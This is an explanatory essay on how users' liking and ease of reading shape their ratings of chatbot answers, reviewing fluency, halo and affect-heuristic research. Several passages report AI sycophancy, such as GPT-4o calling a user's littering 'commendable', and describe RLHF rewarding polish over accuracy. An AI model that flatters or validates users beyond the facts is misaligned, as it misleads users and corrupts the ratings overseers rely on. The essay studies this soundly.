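# How users' feelings about AI answers relate to their judgements of quality and accuracy

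## Feelings, ratings and accuracy as separate measurements

People can react to a chatbot's answer in several ways at once. They may enjoy it, find it easy to read, think it good, believe it true and act on it. Psychologists and computer scientists study how these reactions are related, partly because users rarely check every answer, and partly because developers use people's ratings to rank and train the models behind chatbots. If users judge an answer to be more accurate than it is because they find it pleasant, their ratings will reflect that mistake.

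LMArena, a public website, ranks chatbots by vote: a visitor types a question, reads two answers from different models and picks the better one. Surge AI, a data vendor and a harsh critic of the site, describes a vote on a baking question. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan equals a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan in size. The other gave the difference correctly. The voter chose the wrong one. (The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangle 117, so anyone who poured a recipe for the second into the first would have nearly twice too much batter.)

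Surge AI explains that vote by saying the wrong answer looked more confident. This may be right, but the company infers it from the two texts and reports nothing that the voter said. The voter may have believed the wrong answer because it sounded sure, may have liked the tone and not cared about pans, or may have clicked without reading. A vote records a preference but not the reasons for it. Surge AI also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but that figure doesn't explain why the voters and the company disagreed either.

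Asking people separately which answer they prefer and how correct each one is can show whether those who prefer a wrong answer also believe it is right. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers compared answers to programming questions, one from the 2023 version of ChatGPT and one from a human. They rated each answer for correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and usefulness, then said which they preferred. They preferred ChatGPT's answer about 35% of the time, partly for its polite, textbook-like style, and about 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained wrong information. The 77% figure is less striking given that five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the pool were wrong, and the sample was very small.

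### What each measurement asks

An *affective reaction* is what a user feels about an answer or an assistant, such as liking, enjoyment, satisfaction or irritation. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) measured this by having people read a conversation with a chatbot and rate, from 1 to 7, how satisfying, pleasant, enjoyable and exciting it would be to talk with that chatbot.

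*Processing fluency* is how easy a text feels to read and take in, regardless of its content. A survey could measure it directly by asking "How easy was this answer to read?" Rehani and colleagues asked a similar question about how easy the chatbot would be to interact with, but this is not quite the same, because a chatbot can be easy to interact with and still write prose that is hard to read.

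*Perceived quality* is the user's overall rating of how good an answer is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it directly by asking participants to rate the quality of the model's response on a seven-point scale. The question leaves the criteria open, so one person may give a lower rating because of an error and another because of a cold tone, and the ratings alone don't distinguish between these reasons.

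*Perceived accuracy* is narrower and covers only how correct the user believes the answer to be. The programmers' five-point rating of correctness measures this.

*Actual accuracy* is whether the answer is correct by a standard independent of the user. A questionnaire can't measure this, so someone has to check the answers. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* compared 517 ChatGPT answers with the accepted human answers, official documentation and tutorials, and counted an answer as correct only if it had no factual, conceptual, code or terminological error. By that standard, 52% were incorrect. The labelling took about 216 person-hours, which partly explains why people use ratings instead.

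*Discrimination* is how well a user's judgements separate correct answers from wrong ones. In its simplest form it is a difference between two averages,

$$D = \bar{a}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the mean perceived accuracy that users give to each sort of answer. Someone who gives every answer 4 out of 5 has a discrimination of zero, even if four-fifths of the answers happen to be right. Users are not always that blind. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of on-screen indicators of factuality, participants' intention to use the chatbot again averaged 3.58 after correct answers and 1.755 after incorrect ones. That item concerns reuse, not correctness, and the indicators may have done some of the work, but these participants clearly did not treat all answers alike.

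*Reliance* is acting on an answer, as opposed to saying that one trusts it. Questionnaires can only record intentions ("I would interact with B in the near future", where B is the chatbot, in Rehani and colleagues' study) or reported habits ("I often double-check AI responses for accuracy", in *When Should I Trust This?*), so behaviour is better evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) measures how often people reached the right answer after the chatbot had given them a wrong one. The more a participant trusted the chatbot, the worse they did on those questions.

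Some questionnaire items deliberately combine feelings and accuracy. In *Personality over Precision* (2025), users rated how far they agreed that ChatGPT's human touch would make them choose it over Google when looking something up, even if some of its answers were "incorrect or misleading". People who agree know that the answers may be wrong and still prefer the human touch, so their agreement is not a misjudgement of accuracy.

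### Measuring trust

The word "trust" covers at least two beliefs: *performance trust* is the belief that a system is capable and dependable, and *moral trust* is the belief that it is honest and well-meaning. Many studies of sycophancy and warmth need to distinguish the two, and Cheng and colleagues used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) to do so.

Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe how they built it. They began with 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness and expected people's ratings of them to fall into two groups, but found four. In a later study Ullman gave 92 people 41 such terms to sort into anywhere from two to six bins, with no labels provided. Most people (74%) used four bins or more, and the names they gave their bins clustered around competence, dependability, morality, honesty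 and caring. The second version of the measure therefore has five subscales of four items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists them in full:

| Broad factor | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
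| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Participants rate how well each word fits the system. They can also tick "Does Not Fit", which is useful because some people find it absurd to rate the integrity of software. Researchers often shorten the list. The preprint of the sycophancy study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), gives the ten items its participants saw: four for performance trust (dependable, capable, consistent, meticulous) and six for moral trust (moral, truthful, considerate, has integrity, genuine, has goodwill).

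The measure has some weaknesses. Malle and Ullman report that the subscales often correlate above .50 and that analyses of people's ratings usually recover only the two broad factors, so the measure may not separate similar qualities, such as sincerity and kindness, in practice. In the measure's favour, they also report that information about an agent's kindness changed scores on the Benevolent subscale more than on the others. The HRI Scale Database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of scales for human-robot interaction, rates the second version at 23% on its checklist for scale development, though it notes that much of the missing detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

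The moral trust items "considerate" and "has goodwill" come close to describing a warm manner. When a friendly chatbot scores higher on moral trust, some of the rise may therefore mean only that participants noticed it was friendly, without being any more inclined to believe it.

### Factual and social sycophancy

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user beyond what the facts or merits warrant. Factual sycophancy concerns claims that someone can check. For example, if a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the assistant agrees, anyone with an atlas can confirm that the assistant is wrong.

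Cheng and colleagues use the term *social sycophancy* for sycophancy about the user's actions and self-image, where there may be no correct answer to compare with. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of their cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. The reply from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described the intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate. Such replies often use *validation*, which means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are justified.

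An assistant can flatter a user while contradicting what the user said. Suppose a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers, in Cheng and colleagues' example, "You did what's right for you." A test that checks only for agreement with stated claims would miss the flattery.

In the example of the rubbish on the tree, it is not obvious what accuracy means. Cheng and colleagues use the verdict of a Reddit forum as their standard, which is a reasonable substitute but still the opinion of a crowd with its own norms. Measuring discrimination in the strict sense, meaning how well users tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, requires known correct answers, which most advice lacks.

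### Why a correlation settles so little

Suppose a survey finds that people who like an answer more also rate it as more accurate. Liking the answer may have raised the rating, but it is just as possible that people liked the answer because they judged it accurate. The answer's quality could also have produced both the liking and the high rating, without either affecting the other.

How much people like an answer and how accurate they think it is can correlate simply because both depend on how good the answer is. If the merit of an answer correlates at .5 with each, and nothing else connects the two, then liking and rated accuracy will correlate at .5 × .5 = .25. Correlations in this field are often about that size. Rehani and colleagues found that the more excited and enthusiastic a chatbot seemed to readers, the better they rated its information, with a correlation of .26 in each of two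 samples of just over 290 people. The chatbot's apparent enthusiasm may have raised the ratings, but the readers also saw different conversations, some no doubt better than others, which could produce the same pattern. So could raters who give high scores on every question.

Surveying more people gives a more precise correlation but does not rule out any of these explanations.

### Holding the substance fixed

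An experiment can separate the effect of an answer's presentation on perceived accuracy from the effect of its content. Researchers could write one answer in two styles, such as confident, friendly prose and flat prose, keeping every claim the same, and randomly assign people to read one version. Because both groups receive the same information, any difference in perceived accuracy must come from the presentation. In the cake-pan case, researchers would show the wrong answer in both styles and measure how many people believe each version.

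When an experiment varies how an answer is presented, it is hard to keep the claims the same. A confident rewrite tends to drop words like "probably", and "the pans are probably equal" is a different claim from "the pans are equal". Presentation might also affect ratings through something other than feelings. Neat formatting might make people like an answer, but it might also make the answer easier to read or strike them as a sign of expertise. To tell which, the experimenter also has to measure how people feel about the answer and how easy they find it to read.

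The complementary experiment keeps the presentation fixed and changes the substance, so people see a correct and an incorrect answer in the same tone. This directly measures discrimination, or how well people tell the two apart. It also tests whether judging an answer to be accurate can make people like it more. If they enjoy the correct answer more, something about the content must be the reason.

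Cheng and colleagues varied both the verdict and the tone of AI replies in one of their studies. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four disputes in which a Reddit forum had found the poster to be in the wrong and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o's own reply served as the sycophantic version. The researchers then had the model write a reply with the opposite verdict, using the human commenter's arguments in GPT-4o's usual style, and rewrite both replies in the tone of a close friend. Siding with the user raised rated quality by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The friendly tone made no significant difference to rated quality.

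The reply's substance affected the ratings, but its tone, at least the tone tested, did not. This is limited evidence about feelings, because the substance, "you are not in the wrong", is also pleasant to hear. Participants may have rated the reply highly because it pleased them, or because they had taken the poster's side and thought it was right. The questionnaire had no items on enjoyment or correctness, so the two explanations can't be separated. Factual questions make this easier, since few people have a stake in the answer to a question such as the area of a cake pan.

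Researchers and developers interpret this kind of evidence in three broad ways. Some think users rely on their feelings instead of checking answers, either through a halo effect (a general impression alters ratings of separate attributes) or through attribute substitution (users unknowingly answer "does it feel right?" instead of "is it true?"). Others think feelings are a reasonable cue, because clear and considerate answers are often better and nobody has time to verify everything. Still others consider feeling part of quality, so they don't think users are mistaken when they give higher ratings for respect or ease.

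Experiments can at least partly settle three disputed questions: whether presentation alone changes how accurate an answer seems, whether agreement and validation raise ratings and trust, and whether users who notice flattery trust the AI less. Two practical disputes depend on the results. One is whether developers should keep using approval to rank models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. The other is whether an evaluation of sycophancy should record how users feel as well as whether the answers are correct.

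## The view that a good feeling replaces checking

On this view, someone who finds an answer pleasant or easy to read takes that feeling as a sign that the answer is right. They don't look the claim up or compare it with what they already know, because the feeling comes sooner and seems good enough. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments that predate chatbots and concern lecturers, trivia and hazards such as nuclear power.

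### Answering an easier question

*Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2012), a chapter that dates from 2002, begins with a survey of 84 people at psychology conferences in 1969. The respondents, some of whom had written statistics textbooks, put too much trust in the results of small samples. Most of them could have worked out the right answers with a brief calculation, but they apparently guessed instead. Kahneman and Frederick explain such guesses as attribute substitution.

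Kahneman (2018) describes the process in the online text of his Nobel lecture. Suppose someone asks you what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year. You probably don't know, but you can quickly tell whether examples of fast break-ups come to mind, and you turn that impression into a percentage. You could notice the substitution through slower, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2, but you usually don't, because the substitute is relevant to the question and you feel confident in it.

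The strictest test of substitution used a short sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who was orderly, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had, and a third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in them. The researchers wrote the sketch so that Tom resembled students in the less popular fields (resemblance and popularity correlated at −.65), and told the third group that it was based on dubious personality tests from his schooldays. Careful reasoners should therefore have favoured the popular fields, but the average rankings for likelihood and resemblance correlated at .97.

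This is much better evidence than an ordinary correlation, because the easy cue and the sensible answer led to opposite rankings. But the .97 was calculated from group averages, so it doesn't show that every individual relied on resemblance alone.

Kahneman accepts that people sometimes reinterpret a question, for example by reading "likely" as "similar", but doubts that this explains these results. In a companion study about a woman called Linda, 89% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Reinterpretation is a more plausible explanation in chatbot surveys, where someone who rates a friendly answer 6 out of 7 for accuracy may have misjudged its accuracy or may have read "accurate" loosely as "good".

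Kahneman argues that feelings, like resemblance, can serve as substitutes. He cites a survey that asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at .66 when the dating question came first. In his interpretation, the dating question prompted a feeling about one part of life, which students then used to judge their lives as a whole.

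### One feeling behind several ratings

People use what psychologists call the *affect heuristic* when they rely on liking or disliking to answer a harder question. Much of the evidence comes from how people rate hazards. They tend to rate the things they consider risky as less beneficial, even though risky activities tend to have large benefits, since societies ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that people derive both ratings from one overall feeling about a hazard such as nuclear power.

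If so, information about risk should also change the rating of benefit. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon (the paper gives both 213 and 219) rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text had not mentioned any. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the changes in the two ratings correlated at −.75.

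Individual answers varied more than these averages suggest. The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and the opposite way in 23%. Finucane and colleagues also didn't measure how anyone felt, and they acknowledge that their studies don't rule out reasoning. A reader might, for example, have reasoned that an industry the government regulates so closely is probably worth having. The basic pattern does seem solid, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

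In their other experiment, which is more relevant to checking, 54 students in Australia rated 23 hazards, either with unlimited time or with 5.2 seconds for each rating. People in a hurry have less chance to think, so they should rely more on feeling. Across people, risk and benefit ratings for the average hazard correlated at −.12 without time pressure and −.37 with it. Within each person's ratings, the difference was smaller (−.33 against −.45) and only borderline significant.

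The halo effect is closely related. For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed a Belgian lecturer with a marked accent in English answering the same questions in two ways. He was friendly and respectful towards students in one film and cold in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust them to do the reading. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one film and rated how much they would like him on an eight-point scale. The average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

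Most of those who saw the warm version also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, and hardly anyone in the cold group did. He might have smiled more when he was being nice, so the researchers showed the films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two. (A silent film can't settle whether his accent changed.)

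When the researchers asked some students whether liking him had affected these ratings, most said it hadn't. They asked others whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version tended to say that these had made them like him less, which seems to get cause and effect backwards. If chatbot users are similar, asking them whether a friendly tone swayed their judgement won't reveal much.

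However, the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, unlike the accuracy of an answer. Two other experiments tested judgements that are more like judging accuracy. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who were led to believe that a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher. Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it. The students had the whole essay in front of them and could have judged it on its merits. The effect was especially large when the essay was poor.

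### Ease of reading, truth and learning

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before. One explanation is that repetition makes the statement easier to take in, and readers who don't know why it feels easy treat the ease as a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes a statement easier to read should also make it seem truer.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested this by varying the colour of text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones more often.

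The colour of a sentence has no bearing on where Osorno is, so this is a clean demonstration. The effect is small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with about half a standard deviation for repetition in a 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues. It is also a shift towards answering "true". If clear print makes every statement seem slightly truer, people remain just as able to tell true statements from false ones.

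Ease can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) showed students a 65-second video of a lecture, delivered either fluently or haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version felt they had learned more, but they hadn't. So short a video leaves little time to learn, and later experiments used more realistic material. *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) used a 22-minute lecture, which an instructor gave in either a confident, deliberate manner or a hesitant, disengaged one.

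The later findings are mixed. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the same gap between confidence and learning in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) found that delivery can affect what students learn as well as what they think they have learned. Students who feel they are learning more from a fluent lecturer may therefore sometimes be right.

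### Why chatbots fit the pattern

Substitution is most likely when the real question is hard and a related impression comes to mind easily. Chatbot answers often meet both conditions. Checking takes effort, and the labelling in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* took about 25 minutes per answer. Many users couldn't do such a check even if they had the time. People tend to ask a chatbot about drug interactions or tenancy law because they don't know the subject, so they have little to compare the answer with.

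The feeling, by contrast, takes no effort and comes early. Finucane and colleagues draw on the psychologist Robert Zajonc, who argued in 1980 that emotional reactions often come first and that they guide later thinking. A user must read a claim before checking it, and by the time they have read it, the text already seems clear or muddled, friendly or curt.

Clear writing may also be a worse guide than it used to be, because chatbots write almost everything clearly, including their mistakes. Kahneman compares heuristics to judging how far away a mountain is by how blurred it looks. This works fairly well, but people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on clear days, and they seldom correct for this even though they can see the weather. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, found that 81 readers with no other cue to accuracy rated fabricated texts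 6.28 out of 10 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. All the texts were polished, so the study shows that readers couldn't tell true from false, but not that polish was the cause.

The problem could extend to formal evaluations of chatbots. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Amazon's AI researchers, argues that people who assess AI text can confuse fluency with truthfulness. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 measured factual correctness and completeness by asking people for ratings on a scale. If the position paper is right, some of those ratings partly reflect how well the models write. It recommends breaking an answer into single facts and judging each one separately.

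### What the view predicts

If a good feeling replaces checking, people should judge a more pleasant or readable version of an answer to be more accurate even when its claims are the same. But a halo effect could produce the same result without changing how much people check. The view also implies that pleasing presentation raises the perceived accuracy of wrong answers more than that of correct ones.

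A simple model shows why. Suppose users check a fraction $c$ of answers. They give an average accuracy rating of $H$ to correct answers they have checked, $L$ to wrong answers they have checked, and $F$ to anything they haven't checked, where $F$ depends only on how the answer feels. The average ratings are

$$\bar{a}_{\text{correct}} = cH + (1-c)F, \qquad \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}} = cL + (1-c)F$$

and discrimination, the difference between them, is $c(H-L)$. Now make all the answers more pleasant. $F$ goes up, which helps correct and wrong answers equally. If users also check less, so that $c$ falls by some amount $k$, wrong answers gain more than correct ones by

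$$k(H-L)$$

and discrimination falls by the same amount.

For example, suppose that on a seven-point scale users give 6 to answers they check and find correct ($H$), 2 to answers they check and find wrong ($L$), and 4 to answers they don't check ($F$). If they check half the answers, correct answers average 5 and wrong ones 3. If pleasant wording raises $F$ to 5 and cuts checking to 30%, the average for correct answers rises slightly to 5.3, while the average for wrong ones rises to 4.1. If users still check half the answers, both averages rise by half a point, and users can tell correct answers from wrong ones as well as before.

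A larger rise in ratings for wrong answers than for correct ones would suggest that people are checking less, whereas an equal rise would not. But wrong answers could also gain more because correct answers may already be near the top of the scale, with little room to improve. This could also explain why the poor essay benefited most in Landy and Sigall's experiment. People who know nothing about a subject and can't look it up can't check either kind of answer, so for them both kinds should gain equally. Researchers should therefore look for the difference among users who know enough to catch the mistake.

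Observing checking directly would be better still. If the view is right, users should open fewer sources and spend less time verifying an answer when it is pleasant. The effect should grow under time pressure and shrink when people are prompted to be careful, since Kahneman argues that greater vigilance and stronger reminders of the relevant rules both make correction more likely. Researchers could also adapt the Tom W. design by choosing a set of answers in which the pleasant ones are more often wrong. One group would rank the answers by pleasantness and another by accuracy. If people substitute pleasantness for accuracy, the two rankings should be nearly the same.

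A large experiment would count against the view if people clearly enjoyed one version of an answer more but didn't rate it as more accurate. So would a finding that people who are able to check do so just as often when the answer is pleasant, and that pleasantness raises their ratings of correct and wrong answers equally. This second finding would be consistent with a halo effect, but not with the idea that feeling replaces checking. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone made no significant difference to rated quality, which is mild evidence against the view, though they didn't ask about accuracy. Supporters of the rival view, that feelings are a reasonable cue, can also cite experiments in which people stop relying on ease or mood once they learn what caused it.

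### From lecturers and trivia to conversation

The trivia experiment is probably the furthest from ordinary chatbot use. A student who has never heard of Osorno has almost no information to judge by, so even the colour of the text can affect the decision. A chatbot's answer usually contains reasons and details, some of which the user can compare with what they know. *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016), an article on the teaching and learning website Improve with Metacognition, expresses doubt that such contrived effects carry over even to how students study. It suggests that researchers examine more realistic differences, such as how fluently an instructor speaks.

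The lecturer experiments are closer to chatbot use, since a chatbot also explains things at length in a recognisable manner. But a chatbot user, unlike a student watching a film, can ask where a claim comes from or repeat the question to see whether the answer changes. This could expose an error or produce another fluent, reassuring paragraph, and experiments with filmed lecturers can't show which is more common.

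Most of these participants also saw the material only once and had nothing to lose by misjudging it. People who use a chatbot every day have more chance to learn when to distrust it. Elangovan and colleagues cite product design research which found that looks influence users heavily at first but much less over time, as usefulness comes to matter more. The influence of pleasant answers could fade in the same way, but only where users discover the mistakes. A user told to put too much batter in a cake pan will find out within the hour, but may repeat a wrong date for a treaty for years.

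## The view that a good feeling is evidence or part of quality

It can be reasonable to trust an answer because you like it. If a chatbot's pleasant answers are more often correct than its unpleasant ones, liking an answer is some evidence that it is accurate. People can also argue that comfort, respect and clarity are part of what some answers are for, which would make the feeling relevant to quality regardless of accuracy. Researchers can test the first claim by counting how many liked answers are correct, but the second is harder to test because it depends on what the user wanted.

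### When liking is evidence

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, to a user who can't check any. The user likes 80% of the correct answers (56) and 50% of the wrong ones (15). A liked answer is therefore correct 79% of the time (56 of 71), compared with 70% for all answers. The answers the user doesn't like are more revealing, because only 48% of them (14 of 29) are correct.

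In general, let $r$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the share of correct answers that the user likes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the user likes. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{liked}) = \frac{rh}{rh + (1-r)f}$$

This is higher than $r$ whenever $h$ is greater than $f$. Psychologists call a cue *ecologically valid* when this is true in the setting where people use it. The user doesn't need to know $h$ or $f$, or even notice the cue. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, give an example in which students judged whether San Diego or San Antonio had more people. German students, who often knew only San Diego, were right more often than American students, who knew both. Big cities appear in newspapers more often, so the city people recognise is usually the bigger one.

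Reber and Unkelbach make a similar case for processing fluency. They use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if the mental process behind it produces true beliefs often enough, which they take to mean more than half the time. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and they think most statements people hear are true, partly because speakers usually say what they believe. A true statement should also come up more often than any one false alternative. The Great Pyramid, for example, has one correct height but many possible wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure most often.

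Their calculation gives weaker support than it seems to, because it assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to take in. In the chatbot example, this would mean that $h = f$. The formula then returns $r$, so an easy statement is probably true only because most statements are. In their illustration, 90% of easy statements are true, and people call 60% of those statements, true or false, true (a figure based on an experiment with 71 students). Those people are right 58% of the time, while someone who ignored the feeling and called every statement true would be right 90% of the time.

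Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that the assumption may be wrong, and that ease would be a better cue if false statements felt harder. There is some evidence that they do, since people have rated true calculations as easier to read than false ones. The pyramid argument also supports this, because true statements should feel easier if they come up more often. But Reber and Unkelbach note that researchers have hardly measured how often ease and truth go together outside the laboratory.

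A reviewer of their paper gave an example in which ease is strong evidence that a statement is true, but people still shouldn't rely on it. In the example, only 1 in 1,000 of all possible statements is true. A third of the true statements feel easy, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the false ones. An easy statement is then about 250 times as likely to be true as the average statement, but it is still false about three quarters of the time. The opposite could happen with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. Users could safely believe most of the answers they like, even if liking an answer is no evidence that it is right.

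All of this concerns how easy a statement is to take in, but users can like an answer for other reasons. One theory links ease to liking by proposing that ease itself feels good, but the evidence is mixed. *The face of illusory truth* reports that repeated information produced emotional facial reactions that predicted whether people judged it true. It also describes an earlier study in which repetition affected belief about equally for positive and negative statements.

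### Learning what a feeling means

If people have learned from experience to trust claims that are easy to process, different experience should teach them to distrust such claims. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this by first showing participants statements they knew to be true or false, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw the true statements in easy-to-read colours and the false ones in hard-to-read colours, and the other group saw the reverse. Both groups then judged unfamiliar claims, including one about how cactuses reproduce.

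People who had seen easy-to-read truths were more likely to believe the easy-to-read claims, while those who had seen easy-to-read falsehoods were more likely to believe the hard-to-read ones. The reversal also occurred with claims that felt easy because participants had seen them before, though later experiments haven't always found this.

Related work suggests that the link between how easy a claim feels to process and how true it seems can vary. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, conclude that the feeling of ease arises automatically but that people can change how they interpret it. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repetition can make a claim seem more fake as well as more true.

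Chatbot users could presumably learn to distrust polish too, if they found out often enough that polished answers were wrong. But this was unusually easy to learn for Unkelbach's participants, who knew which statements were false and saw colours that matched truth and falsity perfectly. Colour is also a somewhat doubtful method. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, University of Marburg, 2025) describes two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them any truer.

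People may also discount a feeling once they see that something irrelevant caused it. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) revisit two experiments from their 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a soundproof room and described a happy or sad event from their lives. The researchers told some of them that the room made people feel tense and depressed, told others that it made people feel elated, and told the rest nothing about it. Students who had described a sad event were less satisfied with their lives, but this effect largely disappeared if they could blame the room for their mood.

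In the other experiment, an interviewer phoned students on sunny or rainy spring days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Students called on sunny days were more satisfied, unless the interviewer had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The question presumably reminded students that the rain might be affecting their mood, and they stopped treating that mood as information about their lives.

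In both experiments, pointing out the cause of a mood changed its effect only when the mood was bad. A flattering answer from a chatbot puts people in a good mood, and if people rarely ask why they feel good, they may not discount the feeling even when the flattery is fairly obvious.

The weather result now looks doubtful. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million, and neither found that weather affected life satisfaction. The 1983 difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. Simonsohn adds that this doesn't refute the theory that people use moods as information, and Schwarz pointed out to him that the surveys hadn't measured mood. But larger experiments that directly put people in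 good or bad moods have also mostly found no clear effect on life satisfaction. The general idea has other support. Schwarz and Clore cite earlier research in which physical arousal affected unrelated judgements only when people didn't know its cause.

Even if the idea is right, a chatbot user has a harder task than someone who remembers that it's raining. Rain isn't evidence of how well someone's life is going, so they can ignore the feeling it causes altogether. A user's liking for an answer comes partly from the answer's reasoning and partly from its manner. To discount only the liking that comes from the manner, the user would have to separate the two, and Reber and Unkelbach report that people seem unable to separate ease that comes from different sources.

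### When polish becomes cheap

Suppose the developers of the invented chatbot train it on users' reactions, and its phrasing improves but its accuracy doesn't. Users now like 80% of its wrong answers as well as 80% of its correct ones. Of the 80 answers they like, 56 (70%) are correct. Of the 20 they don't like, 14 (also 70%) are correct, so whether users like an answer no longer helps them judge its accuracy. They would probably think the chatbot had improved, because they like 80 answers instead of 71, but the nine extra answers they like are all wrong.

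Generative AI may have similarly made polished writing in general a weaker sign of competence. Zhang and colleagues argue that polish used to be an imperfect sign because it took education and editing to produce, and that AI now lets people produce it with almost no effort. Their argument draws on the economics of signalling, in which a signal is informative because capable people can send it more easily than others can.

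Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before people widely used such models to write, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a $26 price cut, when most jobs cost between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because tailoring took effort and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

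After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from the earlier period and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes the signal disappears completely, so these figures aren't estimates of what has happened on the site.

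The comparison with chatbots is inexact, because employers use a proposal to judge a worker's ability, whereas chatbot users want to know whether a particular answer is right. But a chatbot can produce a well-worded wrong answer as easily as a well-worded correct one, so the same problem arises. Employers adjusted, perhaps because they found out whether the work got done. Chatbot users often get no such feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one of the readers who couldn't tell true texts from fabricated ones had judged them by "how the text was worded and flowed".

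Some good feelings can still be evidence of quality, even though chatbots can easily produce polished prose. An answer may also please a user because its steps fit together or because it agrees with something they already know, and both are harder to fake than good prose. Reber and Unkelbach cite experiments in which people found sets of three related words easier to process than unrelated sets, even when they hadn't noticed the connection. Ease may therefore partly reflect coherence, which matters for accuracy because contradictory claims can't all be true. Researchers would have to check each chatbot's answers on each kind of question to find out whether users still like the correct ones more often.

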